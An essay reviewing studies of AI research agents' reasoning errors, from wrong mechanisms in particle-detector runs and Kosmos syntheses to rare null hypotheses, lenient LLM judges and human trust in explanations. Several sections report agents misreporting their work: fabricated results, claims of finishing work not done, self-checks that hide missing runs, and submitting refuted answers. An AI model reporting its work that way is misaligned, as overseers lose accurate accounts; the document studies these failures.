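Language models already did fairly well on the original psychology problems two years ago. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked models released up to 2024 ten questions about human errors of belief, including one on the conjunction fallacy, 100 times each. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly correct answers to all ten. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did so for eight, and Llama 3 70B for five.

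A correct answer may mean only that the model recognised a famous problem. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev the original and an edited version of a problem like Linda's. Both asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have it and also belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times and the edited version incorrectly all 500 times. In the edited version, it gave the correct answer a probability of less than 3% on average.

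That result comes from one model and one edited problem, but *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reports a similar pattern across eight models. The models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, and their scores fell by more than 20% when a classic problem was disguised. Recognizing a problem can also cause the opposite kind of error. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a version of the Linda problem in which the description states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the question is whether that is more probable than her being a bank teller. It is, but someone who remembers the answer to the original puzzle will choose the bank teller.

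A model that solved every problem like the Linda problem could still commit the conjunction fallacy in research. The Linda problem asks for a comparison of two statements, but an agent writing up an experiment has only the statement it is writing, such as "the drug lowers blood pressure by relaxing the arteries." To avoid the error, it would first have to notice that this sentence contains two claims, one about the drug's effect and one about its mechanism.

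### Telling muons from electrons

In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) looked for such errors in 28 runs of coding agents working on a particle physics problem. A simulation sends either a muon or an electron through ice past a light detector, which records when each photon (particle of light) arrives. The agent must determine whether the arrival times distinguish the two particles at distances of 10 to 25 metres.

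A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle, so light from one short stretch of its track heads straight for the detector and arrives as an early burst. Stray light from the rest of the track arrives later. An electron sets off a compact shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. The share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first is therefore a good way to tell the two particles apart. In one set of runs at 10 metres, this share was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons. The spread of arrival times, a more obvious measure, is nearly the same for both particles at 10 metres but larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres.

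Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did 20 of the runs, five with each of four prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did one run per prompt. The table shows how many runs had the right result but the wrong mechanism.

| Prompt | What it added to the question and the simulator | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Nothing about how to proceed | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five steps | Fixed distances and a set procedure, with a step for challenging the conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
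| Formula given | The one-nanosecond measure and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| False background | A partly correct claim about spread, and a false claim that electrons give more early light | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

Eulig counted a run only if it met two conditions. The result had to hold, meaning that the agent's method reproduced it from the agent's own data at the distances offered as evidence. The report also had to give a mechanism that contradicted those data or was broader than they justified.

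The totals, 4 of 20 and 3 of 8, understate how common the problem was in runs where it could easily arise. In seven runs the prompt supplied the right measure, and in another seven the agent gave no mechanism for its final measure. Of the other 14 runs, seven had a correct result with a wrong mechanism, and an eighth had an unsupported mechanism and a result that also failed.

The three open-ended runs all made the same mistake. The agents measured the share of photons that arrived in the first 20% to 25% of each event's time range. Electron events had about eight times as many photons as muon events, so they were more likely to include a few very late ones. Late photons stretch the time range, which leaves most of the others in its first quarter. At 10 metres the share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, and at 25 metres, where both particles produced only about four photons, it was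 51% for each. The agents wrongly attributed the difference to the electron's compact shower, which they said produces a sharper burst of early light. In the same data, the share arriving in the first nanosecond was more than twice as high for muons, but none of the agents calculated it. They did say that their measures worked only at some distances.

The false claim in the fourth prompt was nearly the same story, that electrons should give more early light because their showers are compact. All five Claude agents that read it there rejected it. They had instructions to calculate the early share, and their results contradicted the claim. The agents that thought of the story themselves never checked it. The two prompts differed in other respects, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the story was easy to reject once an agent had a reason to check it.

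One of the five agents that rejected the false claim then did the same with an explanation of its own. It chose the spread of arrival times as its main measure and wrote that the geometry of a muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. In its own table, the spread at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons. It also dismissed the one-nanosecond measure, saying that the direction of the difference varied, although muons had the higher share at all three distances in its table.

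The five-step prompt produced no such cases with Claude, but this is weak evidence that telling an agent to challenge its conclusions solves the problem. Four of the five Claude agents given this prompt ended up with measures such as the number of photons and gave no mechanism for them, so they mostly avoided wrong mechanisms by not offering any. Both Gemini models went wrong with the same prompt.

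Some of the contradictions may be noise. Each simulation had only 50 events, and in 10 of 25 such simulations at 10 metres, the two spreads came out in the opposite order to the average. One Gemini 2.5 Flash agent claimed that muons always have the wider spread, found the opposite at 25 metres, and attributed the exception to photon scattering. When Eulig pooled the runs, muons had the wider spread at 25 metres too, so the agent had invented a physical cause for what was probably a random fluctuation. Eulig classified all the runs alone, after they had finished, and says they show only that this failure exists, not how common it is. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* also proposes tests for catching it.

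### Good predictions from the wrong law

A mechanism can be wrong even if it predicts new data well. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, gave a Claude agent measurements from simulated worlds, most of them with altered physical laws. In one type of world, drag increased in proportion to speed to the power of 1.6 instead of speed itself. The agent had to report the law, and Chauhan checked separately whether the reported law predicted new data and whether it was correct.

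Across 20 runs with readable answers, the agent found the right law and predicted well in four, and did neither in seven. In three it found the right law but predicted badly, probably because small errors built up over many orbits. In the other six it predicted well with the wrong law, though one of those came from a type of world that turned out to have a design flaw.

One of the six resembles the error this report is about. The agent's own fit to the drag data gave a power of about 1.54, close to the truth, but the agent reported simple proportion instead, giving simplicity as its reason. Its law still passed the prediction test. Whether the choice was unreasonable depends on how clearly the data separated the two laws, since a simpler law can deserve a higher prior. Chauhan had not finished checking how clearly the data did so, and had graded only 22 of 60 planned runs. Simple proportion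 is also the textbook law, so familiarity may have influenced the choice as much as simplicity did.

Xie and colleagues ran a larger test using real datasets. They replaced the outcomes with ones generated by a known mechanism and renamed the variables so that the agents analysing the data could not rely on a familiar story. A separate model then read only an agent's hypothesis and predicted what would happen under conditions the agent had not seen. The researchers report a "substantial gap" between the agents' hypotheses and the true mechanisms. A vague hypothesis and an attractive but false one can both score badly on this test, so the gap alone is not evidence that appeal misled the agents.

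### Kosmos and its syntheses

Kosmos is an AI research system that the company Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, reading papers and proposing hypotheses. It then writes reports that cite code or a paper for every statement. In *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), experts checked 102 statements from three reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate, but the figure varied with the kind of statement. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

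| Basis of the statement | How the expert checked it | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Tried to reproduce it from the data | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | Looked for support in published research | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Synthesis | Judged whether it was a reasonable inference from the report | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

For the syntheses, the experts were told to assume that the background given from the report was correct and to do no analysis of their own. Wrong numbers therefore can't explain the eight failures. The experts thought those conclusions did not follow even if everything before them was true. The 57.9% measures how often Kosmos reasoned acceptably from its results. The share of its mechanisms that are true could be lower, because a reasonable inference can still be false.

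In one rejected synthesis, Kosmos based a mechanism on a small difference. In a study of mice, a certain type of fat made up 31.0% of a group of brain lipids in animals that had cooled down and 30.0% in animals kept warm. Kosmos wrote that this "modest yet coherent shift" pointed to a change in the lipids that could help preserve cell membranes in the cold. The expert doubted that the difference meant anything. Untreated mice had 30.6%, between the other two groups, and a change of one percentage point might be too small to protect a membrane.

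In an accepted synthesis from the same study, Kosmos made a more modest inference. Levels of two other substances had risen together only in the cooled mice. Kosmos attributed the rise to temperature rather than to the activation of certain brain cells, which had caused the cooling. The experiment had already ruled out this main alternative, because the warm mice had undergone the same activation without the rise.

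Nineteen syntheses are too few for a precise estimate, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The gap between syntheses and other statements is harder to attribute to chance. If the kind of statement made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time. That calculation treats the statements as independent, though they came from just three reports. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and they say it makes claims that are too strong.

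These figures describe a system that Edison has since replaced. In *How We Built Kosmos*, White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) call it "Legacy Kosmos" and describe its successor, an agent that works by writing code and can discuss the research with users during the work. They give no accuracy figures for the new version, and Edison does not appear to have published any since. The benchmark *BixBench3* (2026) tests whether agents can carry out a whole computational biology study from raw data, but it gives them guidance on which methods to use. This task is closer to data analysis, which Kosmos already did fairly well, than to interpreting the results.

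### An independent audit

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) checked four claims Kosmos made about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. It compared each claim with a null model, repeating the analysis thousands of times with randomly chosen genes to show what results chance alone would produce.

| Claim | Data | Result | Random genes that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of DNA-damage genes predicts the p53 response | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% |
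| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% |
| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% |
| A set of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns | 248 patients | Ranked pairs of patients correctly 61.3% of the time | 1.66% |

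The first claim has a plausible story behind it, but the data did not support it. The protein p53 switches on other genes in response to DNA damage, and it depends on signals from the cell's damage-detection system, so cells in which that system is more active before irradiation might have a stronger p53 response afterwards. The correlation was slightly negative, however, and about three quarters of random five-gene sets produced a correlation at least as strong (p = 0.756).

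This is almost exactly what chance predicts. Four cell lines can be ordered in 24 ways, and 18 of them (75%) give a rank correlation at least as far from zero as 0.40. Even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would occur in 2 of the 24 (about 8%), so no result from four cell lines could have met the usual 5% standard. The data could hardly test the hypothesis, so Nusrat and Nusrat overstate the result when they call it refuted, and Kosmos was wrong to present it as a discovery.

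A writer could also have explained the opposite result. Cells with more active damage genes might repair their DNA sooner and leave less damage for p53 to respond to. If a writer can find a plausible mechanism for either result, finding one is very little evidence that the effect is real.

CDO1 did much better. Only 0.39% of random genes had a correlation as strong (p = 0.0039), and Nusrat and Nusrat point out that the gene is not one of the "usual suspects" in radiation research. They call the claim well supported. However, they tested it on the same data Kosmos had analysed. If Kosmos searched 20,000 genes for strong correlations, about 78 would be in the top 0.39% whatever the biology, and it could have picked any of those. The test shows that the correlation is unusually strong in these cell lines, but only new cell lines could show that it isn't a product of the search. Nusrat and Nusrat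 acknowledge that independent data would have been better and that their tests can't establish causes.

The prostate result was ambiguous. The 12-gene score was better than most scores from random gene sets at ranking which of two patients would relapse first (p = 0.0166). But 37% of the random sets had a hazard ratio, which measures how fast the risk rises with the score, at least as extreme. The ranking is probably the fairer comparison, because a hazard ratio depends on the units of the score. A random set whose average barely varies between patients can have a large hazard ratio without separating them well. Even so, the 12 genes may mostly reflect how fast the tumour cells are dividing, which many other sets of genes would also pick up. In that case the score could still predict relapse, but it would be a mistake to conclude that these particular genes have a special role.

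The amount of data could by itself explain why the familiar claim about p53 failed and the surprising one about CDO1 succeeded, since the first had data from 4 cell lines and the second had data from 16. Nusrat and Nusrat also think that published work on metabolism and stress may have led Kosmos to CDO1, in which case biological plausibility helped it find the gene. Their statement that Kosmos "likely rationalized" the p53 claim from known biology is a guess about how it arrived at the claim.

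### Other explanations for the errors

Small samples account for most of what went wrong with the p53 claim and for some of the contradictions in the detector runs. They also create more occasions for a story, because noisy data often produce patterns that seem to need a cause. But the agents in the three open-ended detector runs saw a large, consistent difference at 10 metres and still explained it wrongly, so more data of the same kind would not have corrected them.

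Ordinary mistakes explain another part. Those three agents chose a measure that depended on the number of photons, an easy statistical error, and came up with the physical story afterwards. Research agents also misreport their work when no mechanism is involved. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. An agent whose text often doesn't match its numbers will sometimes describe a mechanism that is inconsistent with them, even when the mechanism is dull.

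Syntheses may also be harder to get right than other statements. On SciConBench, which asks agents to search the web and write conclusions that experts have already reached, the best agent in the original study scored only 0.337 out of 1 for factual agreement, even though the task requires no new mechanism. Mitchener and colleagues did not have experts grade syntheses from human-written papers by the same rules, so their study doesn't show how human scientists compare. Some of the human syntheses would presumably fail too.

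The detector runs and the Kosmos evaluations cannot show how much each explanation contributes, because none of these researchers varied the appeal of a story while keeping the evidence the same. The radiation data would suit such an experiment. One group of agents would receive the measurements with the real names of the five DNA-damage genes, and another would receive them with codes instead. Because the names carry background knowledge, the two groups could reasonably differ on how probable the hypothesis is, but they should agree on how often random genes would do as well, which is about 76% of the time in both versions. If the agents that saw the names were less likely to run that comparison, or reported stronger support from the same numbers, the story would be the likely reason.

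Testing for Koehler's effect requires a different experiment. Several copies of an agent would analyse the same inconclusive data and estimate the probability that a drug lowers blood pressure. Some would then write a paragraph on how it might do so, and others on why it might have no effect. All of them would then give a second estimate. The writing adds no data, so the two groups should still agree. If their estimates diverged, the agents would be treating their own explanations as evidence.

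## Contrary evidence, null hypotheses and weak ideas

The hypothesis that a drug has no effect on blood pressure provides very little understanding, even when it is true, because it connects no observations and proposes no mechanism. Yet null hypotheses like this are often true, because most compounds a laboratory screens do nothing useful. A reasoner that favoured hypotheses for their explanatory appeal would therefore propose too few null hypotheses. It would also revise its views too little, because a result that contradicts an appealing explanation often leaves only the null hypothesis to replace it.

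Neither sign would be conclusive. A null hypothesis can itself be simple, like the fair coin in the earlier example, which had no parameters to adjust. A preference for that kind of simplicity would produce more nulls. A model might also avoid nulls or pass over contrary results for reasons unrelated to explanatory appeal.

### How often models propose a null

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, invited scientists to judge hypotheses that language models had produced from the research questions in the scientists' own preprints (papers posted online without peer review). The invitations covered 121,640 preprints, most of them in biology or medicine and the rest in social science and chemistry. For each paper, a model extracted the background, the central puzzle and the authors' hypotheses. The researchers discarded cases where the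 background or puzzle came too close to stating a hypothesis. They then gave the background and puzzle to 26 models from eight companies and asked each for as many hypotheses as the authors had proposed.

Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied a total of 25,139 usable sets of ratings. In each set, a scientist rated one hypothesis on its novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and on how willing they were to pursue it.

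The count of nulls came from a program trained to recognise claims of no effect, no difference or no relationship, and did not depend on these ratings. Bao and colleagues wanted only "substantive" nulls, where the researcher expects to find no effect. An example is the prediction that bilingualism makes no difference to certain mental tasks once researchers control for social background. "There is no difference in mortality between the two treatments" does not qualify if it is just the formal counterpart of the hypothesis that one treatment saves lives.

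Authors proposed a substantive null in 0.8% of papers, while nearly every model did so in fewer than 0.4%. In a random sample of 10,000 papers, the authors' rate was slightly higher:

| Source | Papers with a null, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Human authors | 103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini | 2 each |
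| o1, o3-mini and OpenAI's Deep Research | 1 each |

The small open models at the top of the table proposed the most nulls, and OpenAI's reasoning models proposed almost none. Searching the web did not help Deep Research. Giving the models the paper's whole introduction made no consistent difference, and the gap was about the same for journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint. The table gives no evidence that capability alone closes the gap, though companies have since released stronger models that might behave differently.

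When a paper's authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did so in 90.6% of cases. At least one model did in the other 9.4%. Bao and colleagues' other figures imply a rate of about 2% across all papers, so the models were roughly five times as likely to propose a null when the authors had. The models seem to respond to some sign that a question suits a null, but they still rarely propose one.

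One of these cases concerned social media and hostility between political parties. The authors predicted that changing the political mix of people's feeds for six months would not alter their hostility, because it comes from stable identities that a short change cannot shift. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would make people warmer towards the other side. The reasoning model o3 predicted this for weak partisans and the opposite for strong ones. The authors' null hypothesis includes a reason why nothing should happen, so a null can also offer a satisfying explanation. But finding that reason takes more work than thinking of a mechanism for an effect.

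These counts show that the models differ from scientists, but not that the models are wrong, since nobody knows how many of the hypotheses are true. The scientists also had their own preliminary results and experience. The prompt asked the models for "publishable" and novel hypotheses, and journals publish few null results, so a model that avoided null hypotheses may have been following instructions. Proposing a hypothesis also doesn't mean accepting it as true. The more direct risk is a bad lot of candidate hypotheses that omits "no effect".

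### Possible causes

Bao and colleagues first suggest the training text as a cause. Scientists often don't publish studies that found no effect (the "file drawer" problem), so the text contains many more claims that something has an effect than claims that it has none. Much of what laboratories know about failed approaches is also never published. Claims of no effect may be even rarer in a model's output than in its training text, since models tend to reproduce common patterns better than uncommon ones.

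Another possible cause is the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Developers do this partly by rewarding answers that people prefer, which can encourage flattery. Someone who asks how feeds affect hostility probably expects an effect. If this training were the main cause, base models should propose clearly more null hypotheses than the assistants built from them.

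The assistant versions of Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3B proposed 71% and 91% fewer nulls than their base models, but the assistant version of OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. Bao and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent pattern. The two large drops still suggest that some kinds of later training reduce the number of nulls proposed, though the OLMo result shows that not all kinds do. All three models are small, and nulls are so rare that a 3% difference could be only one or two hypotheses.

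A model could also acquire a preference for explanatory hypotheses from its training text, since journals may reject null results partly because they explain so little. In that case, the file-drawer problem, in which null results go unpublished, and the preference for explanation would be two descriptions of the same cause. Counting the nulls in a model's output cannot show whether it tends to avoid them or was trained on few of them.

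Bao and colleagues also looked for the pattern in the abstracts of nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science published from 2010 to 2025. The share with no null statement had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This is weak evidence about hypotheses, because an abstract that reports no effect may describe what its authors expected or only what they found. AI polishing is unlikely to explain the rise, since the share of null statements stayed the same when a model polished 100,000 abstracts from 2019. But other things changed after 2022, and Bao and colleagues could not tell which papers had help from AI.

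### Judges that rarely reject

Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research also served as LLM judges, using the same scoring guide as the scientists. The scientists used the whole scale from 1 to 9 and were harsh on weak ideas, while the LLM judges scored nearly everything somewhat above the middle. Explicitly telling the judges to give a 1 or a 9 where a hypothesis deserved it increased the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points.

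The judges' bunched scores also ranked the hypotheses poorly, so a user could not rely on them to pick the best few. Their correlation with the scientists' scores never exceeded 0.35. The judges did better when they compared two hypotheses directly, agreeing with the scientist 53% to 61% of the time, although their choices shifted when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. Independent reviewers at academic conferences agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. A fairly small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings agreed with them 62% to 69% of the time in biology, so the ratings contain patterns that the untrained judges missed.

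DeepSeek R1 and Gemini also scored the authors' hypotheses alongside the models' for 5,000 puzzles. Both rated the models' hypotheses as more novel (7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek R1 and 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini). The survey has no expert ratings of the authors' hypotheses, so it can't show how much of this difference is real. Whether or not it is, a system that kept only the ideas rated most novel would discard many of the human ones.

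None of this shows that the judges confuse an appealing explanation with a true one. A judge that gives everything a 6 or 7 treats appealing and unappealing hypotheses alike. On probability, the authors' hypotheses scored slightly higher than the models', and the difference could be due to chance. The probability scores are also hard to interpret. Under the guide, judges rated how believable a hypothesis sounded, and a probable one "should be intuitive", which is close to rating loveliness. The scientists used the same guide, and their probability ratings predicted their willingness to pursue a hypothesis about two and a half times as strongly as their novelty ratings did.

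### What agents do with results

An agent that runs experiments has more chances to reject a hypothesis than a model that only proposes one. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating a material. In others, the agent had to work out something hidden, such as the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution or the wiring of a circuit. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, all of which are now well behind the strongest models.

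To study the reasoning, the researchers took a sample of 626 runs and coded each in three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled what the agent was doing at each point, such as stating a hypothesis, running a test, receiving evidence, interpreting it or committing to an answer.
2. It then drew links between these points, for example from a result to the judgment it informed.
3. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for set patterns, such as a result with no link to anything later.

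| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never revised a hypothesis | 71% |
| It obtained a result and did not use it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
| It revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% is the share of runs in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. If an agent has a 5% chance of ignoring each result, it has a 40% chance of ignoring at least one in a run with 10 results and a 79% chance in a run with 30. Claude, the strongest of the three models, ignored evidence in 81% of its runs and GPT-OSS in only 35%, which may be because Claude called its tools more often. Claude revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of runs, compared with 13% for GPT-OSS.

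The coding may also have missed some uses of evidence. Claude had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of, and it read each run in overlapping stretches of 20 messages, so it could easily overlook a result that the agent used much later. Three experts who checked 25 runs agreed with Claude's coding 95.7% of the time, but they mostly confirmed labels and links that Claude had made, so their agreement is weak evidence about the links it left out. In one published example of ignored evidence, an agent received a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, then guessed at structures without using the list. But the agent wrote that it was looking back at the list for a certain type of molecule, so another coder might have decided that it used the evidence badly instead of ignoring it.

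Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents steps from an earlier successful run at the start of a new one. In tasks with a known procedure, one or two good steps were enough to raise the success rate. In the harder tasks, agents improved only when they received all but the last one or two steps. Good early reasoning did not generally lead to good later reasoning. However, these results are success rates, so they don't show directly whether the agents given these steps ignored less evidence.

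### Attachment or poor tracking

An agent may ignore a result because the result counts against an explanation the agent is attached to, or because the agent has lost track of it. Several of Ríos-García and colleagues' findings fit losing track better. Agents left evidence unused in 82% of runs on tasks with a known procedure and in 60% of runs on tasks that required hypotheses. Attachment should produce the opposite pattern, because a routine simulation offers little to become attached to. Agents also rarely committed to an answer without testing it (5% to 11% of runs, depending on the model). When a run grew too long for a model to read at once, the software cut earlier tool results to 100 characters, so the agent could no longer see some of the evidence.

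Other findings fit attachment better. Untested hypotheses were more common in the tasks that required hypotheses (63%) than overall. Claude and GPT-4o each left a contradiction unresolved in nearly a quarter of their runs. In one of these runs, Claude was identifying a molecule and had settled on an isopropyl ester. It simulated the compound's spectrum, in which one signal came from six hydrogen atoms, but the same signal in the real data came from three. Claude wrote that the molecule was not an isopropyl ester. Two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, saying that simulations are only approximate.

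Claude remembered that result, because it mentioned the mismatch again in its final answer. But it may have submitted the isopropyl ester because it had found no better candidate, not because the ester was especially attractive. An agent that must submit something may submit a hypothesis it has already refuted. The agents in the detector study are a clearer case of accepting an explanation without checking it, because their own data contradicted the physical explanation they gave for their results.

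Researchers could test the two readings against each other by repeating a contrary result just before the agent answers. This should help an agent that has lost track of the result much more than one that is attached to its hypothesis. If explanatory virtues cause the attachment, it should also be stronger when the hypothesis is lovelier, but none of these studies varied how lovely the hypothesis was.

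### Newer agents

Stronger models still have trouble checking their own work. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to state in advance what a successful follow-up would need. Nine agents then each attempted all 15. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed a check on whether their claims matched the code and records behind them. GPT-6-Astra did best, passing that check on 11 of its 15 submissions, but it also graded the submissions. The grading was strict, since a submission failed the check if it failed a single item.

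In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have finished work that it had not done. The grader found misleading comparisons or conclusions in only 21 submissions, none of them from the three strongest agents. Most of the problems were therefore in how the agents described their own work, and an attractive explanation may not have caused them.

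Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking in 58. Agents took a narrow check as proof that they had met a broad requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It based its completion check on the same schedule, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs finished even though four planned runs were missing. The agent was not defending a theory, and it would have made the same mistake whatever the missing runs' results.

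In 34 of the 64 records, agents recognised that they had missed a requirement and carried on instead of going back. GPT-5.6-Sol found that its method did worse than the existing one on all three materials it was supposed to extend to. It reported the shortfall and framed the paper around it. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent stopped trying to meet its goal, but an agent attached to its method would have been more likely to hide the result or explain it away.

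The clearest evidence against simple attachment comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days for each and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

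Both agents began with ambitious positive claims and soon dropped them. One tried to show that personality traits trained into a language model carry over to behaviour outside the training. It gave up that claim after an early test found no such effect, then used much more computing to confirm the negative result on other models. The other looked for a way to detect when new data fall outside what a model for tabular data can handle. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper about their failure. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had misrepresented its experiments to make a claim look better.

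The models could also be critical in this setting. A separate copy of the model that saw only the finished draft did not recommend acceptance in any of 15 rounds of review, whereas the judges in Bao and colleagues' study rarely gave a low score. But both of the agents' papers were poor, so these reviews don't show whether the model could have recognised a good one. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and did not start again. They also forgot instructions as the days went on, including the page limit, which is consistent with poor tracking.

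Kirgis and colleagues disagree about why the agents didn't start again. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others suggest "epistemic lock-in". Lock-in is closer to attachment, though the agents held on to a line of work rather than an appealing explanation. The task may have contributed, since each agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

The negative results were not well supported either. The agent working on tables tried six signals from inside one kind of model and concluded that no useful signal existed there. The expert who reviewed the paper called this "a huge leap". The evidence supported only the modest null that these six signals failed, but the agent's conclusion also covered every signal that nobody had tried. Encouraging models to propose more nulls would not prevent this mistake, because the agent had already proposed one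 that was far broader than its evidence allowed.

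## How human reviewers respond to appealing explanations

The expert who called the agent's conclusion "a huge leap" knew the field and was reading the paper to grade it. Many people overseeing AI research will know less or have less time. Whether they notice that an explanation goes beyond its evidence depends on what people find convincing. Psychologists were studying this long before language models could write explanations.

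### Irrelevant detail and inherent causes

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view. A bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, just restated the finding. Some versions of each also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the logic.

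The participants were 81 people with no training in neuroscience, 22 students taking a course in it and 48 experts. All three groups found the good explanations more satisfying than the bad ones. According to the abstract, which The New Atlantis quotes, the two non-expert groups also found explanations more satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience, especially if the explanation was bad. The experts did not. The irrelevant neuroscience sounded like a mechanism but supplied no causal step, so the study is close to a pure test of how much a mechanism appeals to people.

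It's harder to say how much the effect matters. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* points out that nobody knows whether a given shift on a satisfaction scale is large or small. People can also find an explanation satisfying without believing it.

Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) replicated the effect in four experiments with 385 students. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the rated quality of both good and circular explanations, and brain images made no further difference. The first study in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), with 322 people, tested whether the neuroscience versions appealed only because they were longer. Length did make explanations more satisfying, but neuroscience had a separate effect. In the second study, 255 people chose between a good explanation and a bad one. They usually chose the good one, except when only the bad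 one contained neuroscience. Berger, reporting on later work at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a broader preference for explanations that refer to a more fundamental science, although good explanations still did better than bad ones.

Experts probably resisted the irrelevant neuroscience because they knew enough to recognise it. Scientists have less of this protective knowledge when the subject is unfamiliar. Horne, Kobaş and Cimpian (2025), in *Historical and experimental evidence that inherent properties are overweighted*, studied the tendency to explain things by their own properties instead of their surroundings or relations. Aristotle, for instance, held that a stone falls because of its earthy nature, whereas Newton attributed the fall to an attraction between the stone and the earth. Horne and colleagues reviewed major changes of explanation in the history of Western science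 and found that the first explanations tended to cite inherent properties, while later ones included more outside factors.

They also ran seven experiments with 1,673 lay adults and children and two with 275 scientists from leading departments. Even the scientists gave inherent properties more weight than established science does, but they were explaining phenomena that were new to them. *The Inherence Bias in Scientific Explanation* (2023) is the researchers' preregistered plan for a study in which chemists, biologists and neuroscientists would explain findings from astrophysics. *Examining the Inherence Bias in Practicing Scientists* (2024) is their plan for one in which scientists at the University of Edinburgh would explain unfamiliar phenomena.

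Horne and colleagues attribute the bias to limits on attention and memory, which narrow the range of hypotheses people think of at first. The bias is therefore more a source of bad lots than a preference for attractive explanations. Suppose an AI reports that one cell line survived a drug because of a gene it carries. A reviewer with this bias might never ask whether that cell line was also the only one in a faulty incubator.

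### Explanations attached to AI answers

An explanation helps someone judge an AI's answer only if it makes them more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with 125 high school graduates. Each judged the AI's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, most of which were too hard for them to solve. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

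The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. A fifth of the participants saw only the question and the answer. The rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation: the reasoning trace (the text the model produced before its answer), a summary of the trace, a justification another model wrote afterwards, or arguments by that other model for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Accepted answers that were wrong |
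|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

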